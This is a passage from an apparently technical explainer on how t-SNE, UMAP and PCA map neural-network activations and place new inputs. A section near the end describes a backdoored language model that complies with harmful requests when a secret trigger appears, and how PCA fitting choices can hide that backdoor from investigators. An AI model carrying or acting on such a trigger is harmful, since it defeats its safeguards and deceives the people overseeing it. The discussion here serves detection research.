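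The strength of the forces helps to explain why the starting positions have so much influence. The attraction between two points is proportional to their affinity times d/(1 + d²). It peaks at d = 1 and falls to a fifth of the peak at d = 10 and a fiftieth at d = 100. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, effectively, only points already near each other in the map attract. The attraction still fades far more slowly than the repulsion, and van der Maaten and Hinton counted its long range as an advantage because it can reunite parts of a cluster that separated early on. But the knotted circle suggests that it is often too weak to rearrange a whole map.

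UMAP has the same weakness. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, ran it 100 times on the digit images from random starts. They rotated, flipped and rescaled the maps to match each other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference, where 0 means identical. The difference averaged 0.78, compared with 0.13 for runs that started from PCA. Adding a pull between distant neighbours reduced the figure for random starts to 0.49, which supports the idea that weak long-range attraction is part of the cause.

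A PCA start seems clearly better, and it is the default in openTSNE, the software that Poličar and colleagues describe. But the arrangement of the clusters then comes largely from the PCA plot and shares its limitations. For data like the Wikipedia paragraphs, where two components capture little of the variance, that arrangement would be only weak evidence of which topics are related. Readers of a published t-SNE map need to know how it was started before they draw conclusions from which clusters are next to each other.

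### What the finished map keeps

t-SNE rewards keeping neighbours together, but it can do so only partly. In the map of 70,000 digits by Böhm and colleagues, on average only 34% of an image's 15 nearest neighbours were still among its 15 nearest in the plane. That is far above chance, which would be about 0.02%, but it means that most of the points right next to a given point are not its closest neighbours in the original data.

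A point's neighbours on a t-SNE map may belong to the same group as the point even when they were not its nearest neighbours in the original data. Van der Maaten and Hinton labelled each handwritten digit with the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% using the original pixels and 5.13% using a two-dimensional map. They made the map with a variant of t-SNE that shows 6,000 images but uses all 60,000 to compute affinities, which may account for some of the improvement. It seems reasonable to trust a t-SNE map to show which group a point belongs to, but much less to show which individual points are most alike.

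t-SNE also groups points by their distances in the data, regardless of the researcher's labels. When van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 400 photographs of 40 people, the ten pictures of some people split into two clusters, usually because the person faced a different way or wore glasses in some of them. Activation vectors for a single concept could similarly split because of differences in phrasing.

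The size of a cluster in the map indicates little about its spread in the original space. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another but otherwise identical, its bandwidths are ten times as large and its affinities are the same. As long as the two are well separated, t-SNE tends to draw them at about the same size.

t-SNE can also lose long-range order. Böhm and colleagues placed 20 clusters of 1,000 points in a row in 50 dimensions, with neighboring clusters 6 standard deviations apart. Standard t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but completely lost their order. They had used a random start and turned off early exaggeration to isolate the effect of the loss, so a PCA start would probably have preserved the order better. When they multiplied the attraction by 30 throughout the run, the row reappeared, but the individual clusters became almost invisible. Activations that change gradually,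 for instance with the harmfulness of a prompt, could involve the same trade-off between showing the groups and showing the progression.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP attracts points more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters are tighter and the white space between them is wider. Böhm and colleagues traced the stronger attraction to a computational shortcut. Each time UMAP pulls two points together, it applies repulsion from only a few randomly sampled points, five by default, instead of from all of them. When they removed the shortcut and optimised UMAP's stated loss in full, repulsion dominated and the maps looked quite different. Ordinary UMAP maps closely resembled t-SNE maps made with the attraction multiplied by about 4 throughout the run. On the digits, this multiplication cut the share of nearest neighbours kept from 34% to 12%, and UMAP's share was similar. The wide gaps in a UMAP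 plot therefore come partly from the balance of attraction and repulsion, and t-SNE would show narrower gaps for the same activation vectors.

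## Why can a fitted PCA place new inputs when t-SNE cannot?

Fitting PCA produces a formula for computing a vector's position on the plot, so a researcher can use it to add new activation vectors later. t-SNE produces only a list of positions for the original vectors, so there is no direct way to add a new one to its map.

### What remains after fitting

Take a fitting set of 3,000 activation vectors with 4,096 numbers each. Once PCA has found the mean μ and the matrix W, it places any vector x at

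f(x) = Wᵀ(x − μ)

The mean has 4,096 entries and W has twice as many, so 12,288 numbers define the projection. The count would be the same for a fitting set of 3 million vectors. The researcher can delete the fitting set and still place new vectors, and each new vector's position doesn't depend on which others are placed with it.

t-SNE solves directly for the positions y₁, y₂, …, y₃₀₀₀. When the run stops, the output contains y₁₇ but no rule for computing it from the 4,096 entries of x₁₇. A 3,001st vector would add two unknowns, its plot coordinates, that the run never solved for.

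PCA is a parametric method, which means that it learns a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. t-SNE is non-parametric because it learns only the positions of the given points. The 6,000 numbers it has to find in this example are the coordinates of those points, not parameters of a function.

t-SNE is more flexible because it doesn't learn a function. In *Parametric nonlinear dimensionality reduction using kernel t-SNE*, Gisbrecht, Schulz and Hammer point out that a non-parametric method can tear or rearrange the data as needed, because the result doesn't have to fit a form chosen beforehand. t-SNE can therefore show groups that no linear projection would separate, but this flexibility also makes it harder to tell which features of a map are artefacts.

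### What one more vector changes

Running t-SNE again on all 3,001 vectors gives the new one a position, but it also changes the calculation for the original 3,000. In the earlier example, a vector had neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the perplexity was 2. If a new vector is added at squared distance 2, the program has to narrow the bell curve to bring the perplexity back to 2, which changes the affinities as follows.

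| Squared distance | Affinity before, σ ≈ 1.16 | Affinity after, σ ≈ 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 (new vector) | – | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

The neighbour at squared distance 4 hasn't moved, but its affinity has fallen to about an eighth of its previous value. The new point changes the similarities in the map too, because their shared denominator Z sums over all pairs. It also repels every other point and attracts its near neighbours.

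Adding or removing one point usually changes the map of a large dataset only a little. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) deleted single points from four datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points and measured how far the rest of the map moved relative to its overall size. The average shifts ranged from 0.033 to 0.074 and generally fell as the datasets grew. So adding a new input is not the main reason a rerun would change an earlier map.

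The larger problem is that a fresh run may not produce the same layout. t-SNE's loss depends only on the distances between points in the map, so a rotated or mirrored map has the same loss as the original. A quarter turn alone would score 1.41 on the measure that Liu and colleagues used, about 20 times their largest average. Clusters can also swap positions, although this is less likely with a PCA start. Fixing the random seed reproduces the map for the same table, but it does not guarantee a similar map once the table has another row.

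Refitting can change a PCA plot just as drastically. *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* (Trosset, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two points, (−1,0) and (1,0), and a single component. PCA picks the horizontal axis and gives the points the coordinates −1 and 1. The original fit places a third point, (0,9), at 0, midway between the others. Refitting on all three points turns the axis vertical and gives the coordinates −3, −3 and 6, so the two original points coincide.

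PCA's advantage is that the researcher can choose not to refit. Without refitting, the plot in this example doesn't show the 9 units separating the new point from the old ones. Trosset and colleagues don't claim that either choice is better in general, since such differences should be ignored in some applications but not in others.

### Nonlinearity is not the cause

t-SNE can't place new points because it optimises the positions of the original points directly, not because it is nonlinear. Nonlinear methods that can place new points are easy to build from either PCA or t-SNE. Linearity is still a common explanation for the difference between the two, and De Bodt and colleagues note that people sometimes call methods that optimise positions directly "nonlinear", when "non-parametric" is more accurate.

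PCA's matrix W is also the one that best reconstructs the data from two numbers per vector. If the vectors have mean zero, it minimises

Σ ‖xᵢ − W(Wᵀxᵢ)‖²

Here Wᵀ reduces each vector to two numbers, and W turns them back into a full vector. If we replace the two matrices with neural networks f and g and train them to minimise Σ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖², we get an autoencoder. Although f can be highly nonlinear, we can still apply it to any new vector.

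The same change lets t-SNE place new points while remaining nonlinear. Parametric t-SNE keeps the original loss but replaces each free position yᵢ with the output f(xᵢ) of a network, and training adjusts the network's weights instead of the positions. *Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure* (van der Maaten, 2009) introduced this method a year after the original t-SNE.

A non-parametric method can produce the same picture as a linear projection. Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) moves points around the plane until the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. If the activation vectors lay exactly in a plane, its best solution would reproduce their arrangement, up to a rotation or reflection, but the method would still return only a list of positions.

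Kernel PCA is an intermediate case. It replaces the inner products in PCA with a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two vectors and is usually nonlinear, such as a bell curve of the distance between them. Trosset and colleagues give the formula for a new vector as

z = S⁻¹Uᵀb

The matrices U and S come from the fit, and b lists the new vector's similarity to every vector in the fitting set, after centring. Kernel PCA therefore has a function for placing new inputs, but that function includes the fitting set. In the running example, this means keeping 3,000 vectors, compared with three for ordinary PCA (the mean and the two columns of W). With plain inner products, the formula gives the same result as ordinary PCA, and the fitting vectors can be combined into W, so they don't have to be kept.

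| Method | Kind of function learned | What to keep | How to place a new vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Linear | Mean and matrix | Apply the formula |
| Autoencoder | Nonlinear | Network weights | Run the network |
| Kernel PCA | Nonlinear | Fitted matrices and the fitting set | Compare with every fitting vector, then apply the formula |
| Metric MDS | None | List of positions | No built-in way |
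| t-SNE | None | List of positions | No built-in way |

Classical MDS belongs with PCA in this table. The two are equivalent for straight-line distances, according to scikit-learn's *Manifold learning* guide, so classical MDS can use PCA's formula for new points.

### How the difference appears in software

In the Python library scikit-learn, a fitted `PCA` object stores the mean and the components, and its `transform` method uses them to project new data. scikit-learn's `TSNE` has `fit` and `fit_transform` but no `transform`. It stores `embedding_`, a table of positions for the vectors it was fitted on. NVIDIA's t-SNE for graphics processors lists the same two methods and also lacks `transform`.

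Van der Maaten explains on the web page *t-SNE* that new test points can't be embedded in an existing map because the method "does not learn an explicit function" from the input space to the map. Van der Maaten suggests rerunning t-SNE on the full dataset, or training a regression model to predict map positions from the input vectors. Other workarounds keep the old points fixed and optimise only the new ones, which is roughly what the `transform` step in openTSNE's *Simple usage* guide does. Each of these adds a step to t-SNE, and that step has its own errors.

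Without `transform`, it is easy to make the mistake of calling `fit_transform` on the new vectors alone. The call runs without an error and returns two coordinates for each vector, but these belong to a separate map, so plotting them on the old one is meaningless. Calling `fit_transform` on a fitted PCA object is also a mistake, because it refits the PCA to the new vectors and discards the old axes.

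### New prompts, other layers and fine-tuned models

A researcher could check whether a new prompt belongs with a group of false answers in one corner of a t-SNE map by rerunning t-SNE with the prompt included. But the group may move in the new map, and the researcher would then have to find it again. It is simpler to skip the map, find the nearest neighbours of the prompt's activation vector among the original 3,000 vectors, and count how many led to false answers.

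Two separate t-SNE maps share no axes. Because any rotation of a map is equally valid, de Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving off labels such as "t-SNE 1" and "t-SNE 2", whereas a label such as "PC1 (13%)" is meaningful on a PCA plot. If French prompts appear on the left in the map of layer 10 and on the right in that of layer 11, the switch isn't evidence that the model moved them. The same applies to maps of a model before and after fine-tuning. Comparisons have to use features that don't depend on orientation, such as how thoroughly the languages mix. Rotating one map to match the other can help, but it can't undo a rearrangement of the clusters.

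Separately fitted PCAs also have different axes. But if the vectors in two sets of activations have the same number of dimensions, as they do before and after ordinary fine-tuning, a researcher can fit one PCA and apply it to both sets. Any shift between the sets in that plot is then along known directions in the activation space.

With t-SNE, the nearest equivalent is to run it once on both sets together, which gives each of the 3,000 prompts two points on the same map. This works reasonably well if fine-tuning has changed the vectors only slightly, so that the two versions of a prompt are still near neighbours. If fine-tuning has shifted all the vectors by a large common offset, each vector's nearest neighbours will come from its own model, and the map will probably show two separate groups. The distance between the groups would be a poor measure of the size of the shift, because t-SNE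 preserves very little information about distances beyond each point's neighbourhood.

### When the test data help to draw the map

The lack of a function also causes a problem when researchers train a classifier on t-SNE coordinates. To test the classifier fairly, they hold back some of the data until training is finished. But a held-out vector has no t-SNE coordinates unless it was part of the run, so researchers may embed the training and test vectors together and split them afterwards. The test vectors then influence the positions of the training points, which is a form of data leakage.

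Van der Maaten and Hinton use an example for another purpose that also shows how this can happen. Suppose vectors A, B and C are all equally far apart, with many other vectors between A and B but none between A and C. A and B are then much more likely to belong to the same cluster than A and C are. The variant of t-SNE behind their map of 6,000 digits uses the vectors in between to give A and B a higher affinity, even if those vectors aren't on the map. In ordinary t-SNE, they can have a similar effect by forming a chain of near neighbours that pulls A and B together. If A and B are training vectors and the ones between them are test vectors, the test data can therefore move two training points closer together.

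Van der Maaten and Hinton's own test on those digits has this problem. They found that a nearest-neighbour classifier did slightly better on the map than on the original pixels. They used tenfold cross-validation, in which a classifier labels each tenth of the images using the other nine tenths, but they made the map from all the images before dividing them. The classifier that used pixels had no such help from the test images, so the comparison favours the map. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from this.

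The leak is milder than one that involves labels, because t-SNE doesn't use the labels. The result can still describe how well the map separates those images, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on a later image, which would have no coordinates. A single test vector would hardly matter, judging by the small movements that Liu and colleagues measured. But a test set often makes up a tenth or more of the data, and its members may be each other's near neighbours.

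Labels can also influence the result when a researcher chooses among several maps. Van der Maaten considers it fine to run t-SNE ten times and keep the map with the lowest loss, which doesn't depend on labels. But if the researcher colours the points by class and keeps the run or perplexity that best separates the colours, the labels of the test points have helped to select the map, and a good score on it is partly a result of that selection.

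PCA can leak in the same way if someone fits it on all the rows before splitting them, but they can easily avoid this by fitting it on the training rows and then applying the formula to the test rows. Plain t-SNE doesn't allow this because it produces no formula to apply. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any classification, regression or clustering on two-dimensional maps, partly because the results will reflect the maps' distortions. A linear probe avoids both the leak and the distortions because it learns a function from the full activation vectors of the training rows alone.

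## Can new points be added to a t-SNE map after all?

A researcher can add new points to a finished t-SNE map with an extra procedure called an out-of-sample extension. Some extensions freeze the map and move only the new point until it fits. Others train a neural network on the t-SNE or UMAP loss, and the trained network can then place later inputs. A third kind estimates the new point's position from the positions of similar vectors already on the map. All of these can work well when the new input resembles the data used to fit the map, but unfamiliar kinds of input often land among points they have little in common with.

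### Freezing the old points

The `transform` method in openTSNE keeps every old point where it is. Suppose the old vectors x₁, x₂, … have fixed positions y₁, y₂, … on the map, and a new vector v needs a position w. Poličar and colleagues give the new point its own affinities and similarities:

pᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − v‖² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − v‖² / 2σ²)

qᵢ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − w‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + ‖yₖ − w‖²)⁻¹

Both sums run over the old points only. Ordinary t-SNE averages the affinities in the two directions, but `transform` skips that step, so the new point's affinities add up to 1 on their own. The loss is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q. Its gradient is

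∂C/∂w = 2 Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(w − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − w‖²)

The only unknowns are the two coordinates of w.

In an ordinary run, the points in a crowded region shift to make room for each other. Frozen points can't, so a new point that belongs in the middle of a cluster meets too much repulsion. Poličar and colleagues compensate by multiplying its attraction by 1.5.

They also reduce the learning rate, which sets how far a point moves for a given gradient, to about 0.1, whereas in ordinary runs it is often in the hundreds. Most of this reduction compensates for larger forces on the new point. In an ordinary run, the affinities of all pairs add up to 1, so each of the n points has a total of about 1/n, while the new point has a total of 1. The new point's gradient also has a factor of 2 instead of 4, so the forces on it are about n/2 times as large. A common learning rate for ordinary runs is n/12,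 and dividing that by n/2 gives 1/6.

As a demonstration, Poličar and colleagues mapped 44,808 cells from mouse retinas and then added 27,499 cells from a different study. The new cells landed among cells of the same type. With the fastest approximation, computing time grows in proportion to the number of new points.

UMAP's software also has a `transform` method. *Out-of-Core Dimensionality Reduction for Large Data via Out-of-Sample Extensions* (2024) notes that no paper seems to describe the method explicitly, but that its source code uses a similar mechanism. The code finds each new vector's nearest neighbours in the fitting set and starts the new point at a weighted average of their map positions. It then adjusts the new point using UMAP's attraction and repulsion, keeping the old points fixed.

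The size of the fitting set matters a great deal. *Out-of-Core Dimensionality Reduction* fitted UMAP to random subsets of a dataset of 2.1 million points sampled from a simulated tornado, then added the remaining points with `transform`. The score was the share of each point's 100 nearest neighbours in the original data that stayed among its 100 nearest on the map.

| Points used to fit the map | Neighbours kept |
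|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.6% |
| 65,536 | 27.5% |
| 262,144 | 36.3% |
| All 2.1 million | 37.0% |

Fitting the map to an eighth of the data therefore worked nearly as well as using all of it, but a few thousand points were far too few. Small fitting sets also produced tighter, more distinct clusters with both t-SNE and UMAP. On a map of 3.2 million blood-cell measurements, the most crowded bin of the plotting grid held over 30,000 points with a small fitting set and under 5,000 with a large one. Wide gaps on a map with many added points may therefore be partly due to a small fitting set.

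The time needed to add a point with openTSNE hardly depended on the size of the fitting set. With UMAP, it rose to more than 0.03 seconds per point for vectors of 2,048 numbers. The study also fitted t-SNE to 100,000 simulated flow lines and then added a billion more.

### Why a frozen map hides unfamiliar inputs

The new point's affinities must add up to 1 however far its vector is from all the old ones. The old vectors occupy a limited set of directions. For instance, 3,000 vectors can differ from each other in at most 2,999 directions, which leaves at least 1,097 of 4,096 dimensions in which they never vary. Suppose a new vector v is r units away from the old data along one of these unused directions, and let u be the closest vector to it without that offset. By Pythagoras' theorem,

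‖xᵢ − v‖² = ‖xᵢ − u‖² + r²

The r² term is the same for every old vector, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for pᵢ by the same factor, which cancels. So v and u get identical affinities and land on the same spot for any value of r.

PCA has the same limitation, as the earlier example with the vector (6,4,4) showed. But the researcher can use PCA's formula to compute the distance missing from the plot, while a frozen t-SNE map does not indicate it.

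The extra attraction makes it even harder for a strange input to stand apart. Suppose the new point is at a distance D from the map, and D is much larger than the map. Every old point then pulls or pushes it along nearly the same line. The attraction has a total weight of 1.5 and the repulsion a total weight of 1, so a net force of about 1/D pulls the new point back towards the map, whatever the new vector is.

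New points also have no effect on each other in either openTSNE or UMAP. The benefit is that a point's position doesn't depend on which others the researcher adds with it. But suppose 200 new prompts are in a language that was missing from the fitting set. If t-SNE ran on all the prompts together, each of the 200 would have most of its affinity with the other 199, and they would probably form their own cluster. On a frozen map, each one's affinity is divided among the old points only. The 200 may still land close together if their vectors are very similar, but the old points alone determine where. A reader could easily conclude that the model treats the new language like one of the old ones.

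### Training a network on the loss

Parametric t-SNE, van der Maaten's 2009 method, trains a network to output map positions that give a low t-SNE loss. The loss contains Z, a sum over all pairs of points on the map, so computing Z exactly would mean passing the whole dataset through the network before every update. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, explain that van der Maaten instead split the data into large batches, of 5,000 points for example, and computed affinities and Z separately within each. The loss therefore doesn't directly compare vectors in different batches.

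UMAP avoids this problem by sampling only a few points for repulsion at each step. Sainburg and colleagues used this to train a network, which they call Parametric UMAP, on small batches drawn from the neighbour graph of the full dataset.

The table compares the methods by how often a point's nearest neighbour on a two-dimensional map has the same label as the point.

| Data | t-SNE | Parametric t-SNE | UMAP | Parametric UMAP | PCA |
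|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 38% |
| Pictures of clothing | 78% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 45% |
| Mouse retina cells | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 81% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 25% | 17% | 17% | 15% | 14% |

Parametric UMAP came within about two percentage points of ordinary UMAP on all four datasets. Parametric t-SNE fell further behind ordinary t-SNE, including by ten points on the clothing images. Every method did badly on the photographs because the maps used raw pixels, and two pictures of deer may have few pixels in common.

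Training took longer than an ordinary UMAP run, but usually less than ten times as long. Once trained, the network placed new points only slightly more slowly than PCA and several orders of magnitude faster than the frozen-map methods. A network is therefore a good option for large numbers of activation vectors, such as those from every token in a long text.

A network also returns a position for any vector, including one unlike any in its training data. The loss does not determine where such a vector should go.

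### Estimating a position from similar vectors

Researchers can also treat a finished map as a set of examples and learn to predict positions from vectors. Kernel t-SNE uses a weighted sum of similarities to the old vectors:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Here k is a kernel, as in kernel PCA, and each αᵢ is a pair of numbers to be fitted. In *Out-of-Sample Kernel Extensions for Nonparametric Dimensionality Reduction*, Gisbrecht, Lueks and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the αᵢ. The simplest chooses them so that f reproduces the old positions as closely as possible. Another uses a support vector machine, and the third minimises the t-SNE loss directly.

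They compared these with a frozen map on four datasets of 400 to 5,000 points, fitting each method to 10%, 50% or 90% of the data. The frozen map preserved neighbourhoods less well in nine of the twelve cases. The gap was clearest with 10% of the data, where the frozen map scored 0.18 to 0.49 and the simplest kernel method scored 0.29 to 0.72. However, the results date from 2012, before openTSNE introduced its adjusted attraction and learning rate, so they may understate how well a frozen map works now.

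With a bell-curve kernel, a vector far from all the old ones has similarities close to zero, so f(x) is close to (0,0), the centre of a typical map. A later version of kernel t-SNE divides the similarities by their sum. This stops such vectors from gathering in the centre but tends to put them on top of their nearest neighbours.

*Visualizing and Exploring Dynamic High-Dimensional Datasets with LION-tSNE* (Boytsov, Fouquet and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that handles unfamiliar inputs separately. It counts the old vectors within a set radius of the new one. A typical radius is large enough to include the nearest neighbour of 99% of the old vectors. If at least two old vectors are within the radius, the new point's position on the map is an average of theirs, weighted by 1/distanceᵖ. If there are none, the new point goes in an empty part of the map. If there is just one, the new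 point goes next to it if that neighbour is itself an outlier, and in an empty area otherwise.

Boytsov and colleagues choose p by leaving out each old point in turn and predicting its position from the rest. On handwritten digits, this gave values around 20. A neighbour 20% further away than the nearest one then gets only about 1/38 of its weight, so the method mostly copies the nearest neighbour's position. A smaller p would risk misplacing a new vector midway between two clusters on opposite sides of the map, because the average of their positions could fall in an unrelated cluster.

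They tested a range of methods for adding points to a t-SNE map of 2,500 digits. In one test, they added 1,000 new digits that each had a close match among the old ones, and measured what share of the ten points nearest to each one on the map showed the same digit. The closest matches themselves scored 88%, which is a practical upper limit. In the other test, they added 1,000 images of random noise and measured the distance from each to the nearest old point, as a percentile of the same distance for ordinary points. A clear outlier should be above the 90th percentile.

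| Method | Digits: neighbours with the same label | Noise: distance percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen map, starting at the nearest neighbour | 88% | 97 |
| Frozen map, random start | 33% | 98 |
| Network trained to copy the positions | 79% | 82 |
| Kernel t-SNE, narrow kernel | 88% | 18 |
| Kernel t-SNE, medium kernel | 86% | 85 |
| LION-tSNE | 88% | 100 |

Where a new point ends up on the frozen map depends heavily on where it starts. Points that started at a random position often got stuck in the wrong part of the map. With a good start, this method placed familiar digits as well as any other. It also did fairly well on noise images, although many were still hard to tell apart from members of a cluster. This version kept t-SNE's averaged affinities, so the noise result may not carry over to openTSNE.

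Kernel t-SNE with a narrow kernel was excellent on digits but the worst of these methods on noise, which it put deep inside the clusters. LION-tSNE did best on both tests. It was almost certain to pass the noise test, because Boytsov and colleagues picked noise images that met LION-tSNE's own definition of an outlier. Passing is also weak evidence of how it handles inputs that are only somewhat unfamiliar.

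In a separate test with 60,000 digits, LION-tSNE and parametric t-SNE were about equally accurate on new digits. Parametric t-SNE put the noise images at the 64th percentile, where they would look like ordinary digits.

The network in the table did worse on digits partly because it was trained to copy a finished map. Sainburg and colleagues found that when a network is small, training it directly on UMAP's loss gives a better map than training it to copy UMAP's positions. A network trained to copy can't arrive at a different arrangement that it could represent more accurately.

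### How a small change can move a point to another cluster

Liu and colleagues used a frozen map to study t-SNE itself. They define the leave-one-out map, or LOO-map, as the function that takes any vector x to the position where a new point would have the lowest loss if all the old points stayed fixed:

f(x) = argmin L(y; x)

L(y; x) contains the parts of the t-SNE loss that involve the new point at position y. We can use it to study how a point's position changes as its input changes.

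The LOO-map approximates t-SNE well only if adding one point barely moves the others. The earlier comparison of runs with and without a single point supports this assumption. With 5,000 points, the average shift was only 0.033 to 0.044, though it rose to around 0.06 at a perplexity of 5. The second run started from the first map, so the test shows that one point barely disturbs an existing arrangement, but not that a fresh run would find the same one.

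They then drew 500 points from two overlapping clusters and moved a new input in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. When the input was 47% of the way across, its point on the map was in one cluster, and at 48% it had jumped across the gap to the other.

The jump happens because t-SNE's attraction fades with distance. Suppose two clusters are 20 units apart on the map and a new point is halfway between them, with equal affinity to both. The pull from a cluster at distance d is proportional to d/(1 + d²), which is 10/101, or 0.099, for each cluster. If the point moves one unit to the right, the pull from the right rises to 0.110 and the pull from the left falls to 0.090, so it keeps moving right. Repulsion is too weak at these distances to stop it. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens generally when two clusters of equal size are far apart. A tiny difference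 in affinity then determines which cluster the point joins.

Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because ambiguous inputs look like clear members of one cluster. For example, a prompt halfway between a harmless request and a harmful one could appear firmly among the harmless ones, and a small change of wording could move it to the other side of the map. The effect may be weaker with openTSNE's `transform`, which they didn't test. `transform` scales the repulsion separately for each new point, so it might sometimes leave an ambiguous one in the gap between clusters.

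The other kind is a fracture-inducing discontinuity, which breaks a smooth cloud of points into small false clusters in arbitrary places. It occurs mostly when the perplexity is too low. The loss for a new point then has many small dips, and the point gets stuck in one dip after another instead of moving steadily as the input changes. In the two-cluster example, fractures were obvious at a perplexity of 5.

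### Textures among the deer and trucks

Liu and colleagues studied what happens to unfamiliar inputs in a real network, using ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as deer, trucks and cars. They recorded its 512-number activation vectors for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classes. They then ran t-SNE on all 3,000 vectors together, with a perplexity of 100.

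Some of the textures landed in compact clusters of deer, trucks or cars. Without labels, a reader would have taken them for ordinary members. In the original 512 dimensions, these textures had something in common with both groups, so their membership was much less certain than it looked on the map.

The textures were part of the run from the start in this experiment, so they could attract each other, but some still went to the wrong clusters. If they had been added to a frozen map, they would not have had each other as neighbours, and the problem would probably have been worse.

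Liu and colleagues propose two scores for finding unreliable points, neither of which needs labels. The perturbation score measures how far a point would move on the map if its vector changed by a moderate amount:

max ‖fᵢ(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖

Here fᵢ is the LOO-map for point i with all the others frozen, and λ is the size of the change. The direction e is one of the first three principal components of the data, or its opposite. A high score means the point is near a place where the map jumps.

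The singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position on the map is to extremely small changes in the input. The loss forms a valley around that position, and the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply the valley curves in each direction. The score is one divided by the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. If the valley is nearly flat in some direction, that eigenvalue is close to zero, so the score is very large and a tiny change in the input can move the point a long way.

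Liu and colleagues recommend using the perturbation score to check whether clusters are truly separate, and the singularity score to detect small false clusters. The singularity score can also help set the perplexity. As the perplexity rises, the highest singularity scores fall steeply and then level off, and Liu and colleagues suggest a perplexity near the point where the scores start to level off. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, while a perplexity of 3, obtained with another method, produced many false clusters.

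The texture experiment tested how well the perturbation score could pick out the misplaced textures in three clusters. The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen misplaced texture scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the cluster, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perturbation score | 0.75 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.698 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.410 |

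A score of 0.75 is useful but far from reliable, since one texture in four would rank below a typical cluster member. The advantage over kernel PCA is also small, and the comparison may be unfair to kernel PCA. Liu and colleagues fitted both rival methods to the mixture of textures and CIFAR-10 images so that all three methods had the same data, but people normally fit a detector for unfamiliar inputs only to familiar ones.

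The perturbation score is slow to compute. The exact version took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points. Using approximations and checking only the points at the edges of clusters cut this to an average of 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes in total. The singularity score took 16 seconds for all 5,000 points.

### Which extension to use

If the new inputs are of the same kind as the fitting set, openTSNE's `transform` is a good default because it needs no extra training and leaves the existing map unchanged. For example, a researcher who has already labelled the clusters in a map of prompts could use it to add a second batch of similar prompts. Parametric UMAP is better suited to a continuous stream of vectors, where speed matters and the researcher can plan for it before making the first map.

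LION-tSNE is the best of these for showing that an input is unfamiliar. It can also put similar outliers next to each other, so a new group could in principle become visible, though Boytsov and colleagues didn't measure how well this works. But it detects unfamiliar inputs from distances between the original vectors, so a researcher can do the same without the map, by comparing each new vector's distance to its nearest neighbour in the fitting set with the nearest-neighbour distances among the old vectors. This check is worth doing with any extension, and it would reveal a vector that is 1,000 units from the old data.

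For inputs that may form a new group, like the 200 prompts in a new language, it is safer to rerun t-SNE on all the data, even though the old layout may change. As the textures show, even a rerun doesn't guarantee that the new group will form a separate cluster.

No extension gives a t-SNE map the properties that make a PCA plot easy to interpret. On a PCA plot, adding the same vector to two activations moves both points by the same amount in the same direction, and two points are never further apart than the activations they represent. Parametric t-SNE and Parametric UMAP provide a function from activations to map positions, but it is nonlinear, so the same change in activations can move one point across the map and leave another almost still.

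## What should PCA be fitted on before it is applied to new activations?

A PCA plot shows new activations only along its two axes, and the fitting set determines those axes. If a kind of input was rare or missing in the fitting set, whatever makes it unusual may not appear in the plot.

### Why ten examples were too few

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a language model with a backdoor. The model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They used 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless prompts with similar wording. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream after every layer at the point where the model's reply begins, and joined the results into one vector.

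They then ran PCA twice, each time adding harmful prompts with the trigger to these 626. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when 313 of them were in the fitting set, but not when only 10 were. The model was the same both times, so the gap disappeared because the fitting set changed.

A short calculation shows why the number matters so much. If a share p of the fitting set is shifted by a distance δ from the rest, the shift adds

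p(1 − p)δ²

to the variance along its direction. With 313 triggered prompts out of 939, this is 0.22δ². With 10 out of 636, it is 0.015δ², about a fourteenth as much. Suppose the shift is 10 units long and the second-largest variance in any other direction is 5. The shift adds about 22 in the first case, enough to put it on the plot, but only about 1.5 in the second.

Someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't add hundreds of triggered prompts, because they don't know the trigger. So if a PCA plot of ordinary prompts shows no unusual cluster, that is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

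### Reference, joint and separate fits

There are three common ways to choose the fitting set when comparing groups of activations.

| Design | Fit PCA on | What the plots allow you to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | One chosen set, then project everything else | Positions of old and new vectors, along directions in which the reference set varies |
| Joint | All the groups together | Positions of the groups relative to each other |
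| Separate | Each group on its own | Only features that don't depend on the axes, such as explained variance |

Fitting PCA on a reference set suits questions about how activations change, for example after an ablation, which switches off part of a model to see what that part does. Ning and colleagues recommend reusing one fitted PCA, with the same axis limits, to compare activations between such experiments, because the differences can be subtle. However, an ablation may move the activations in a direction in which the reference set hardly varied, and the plot would then show little or no change.

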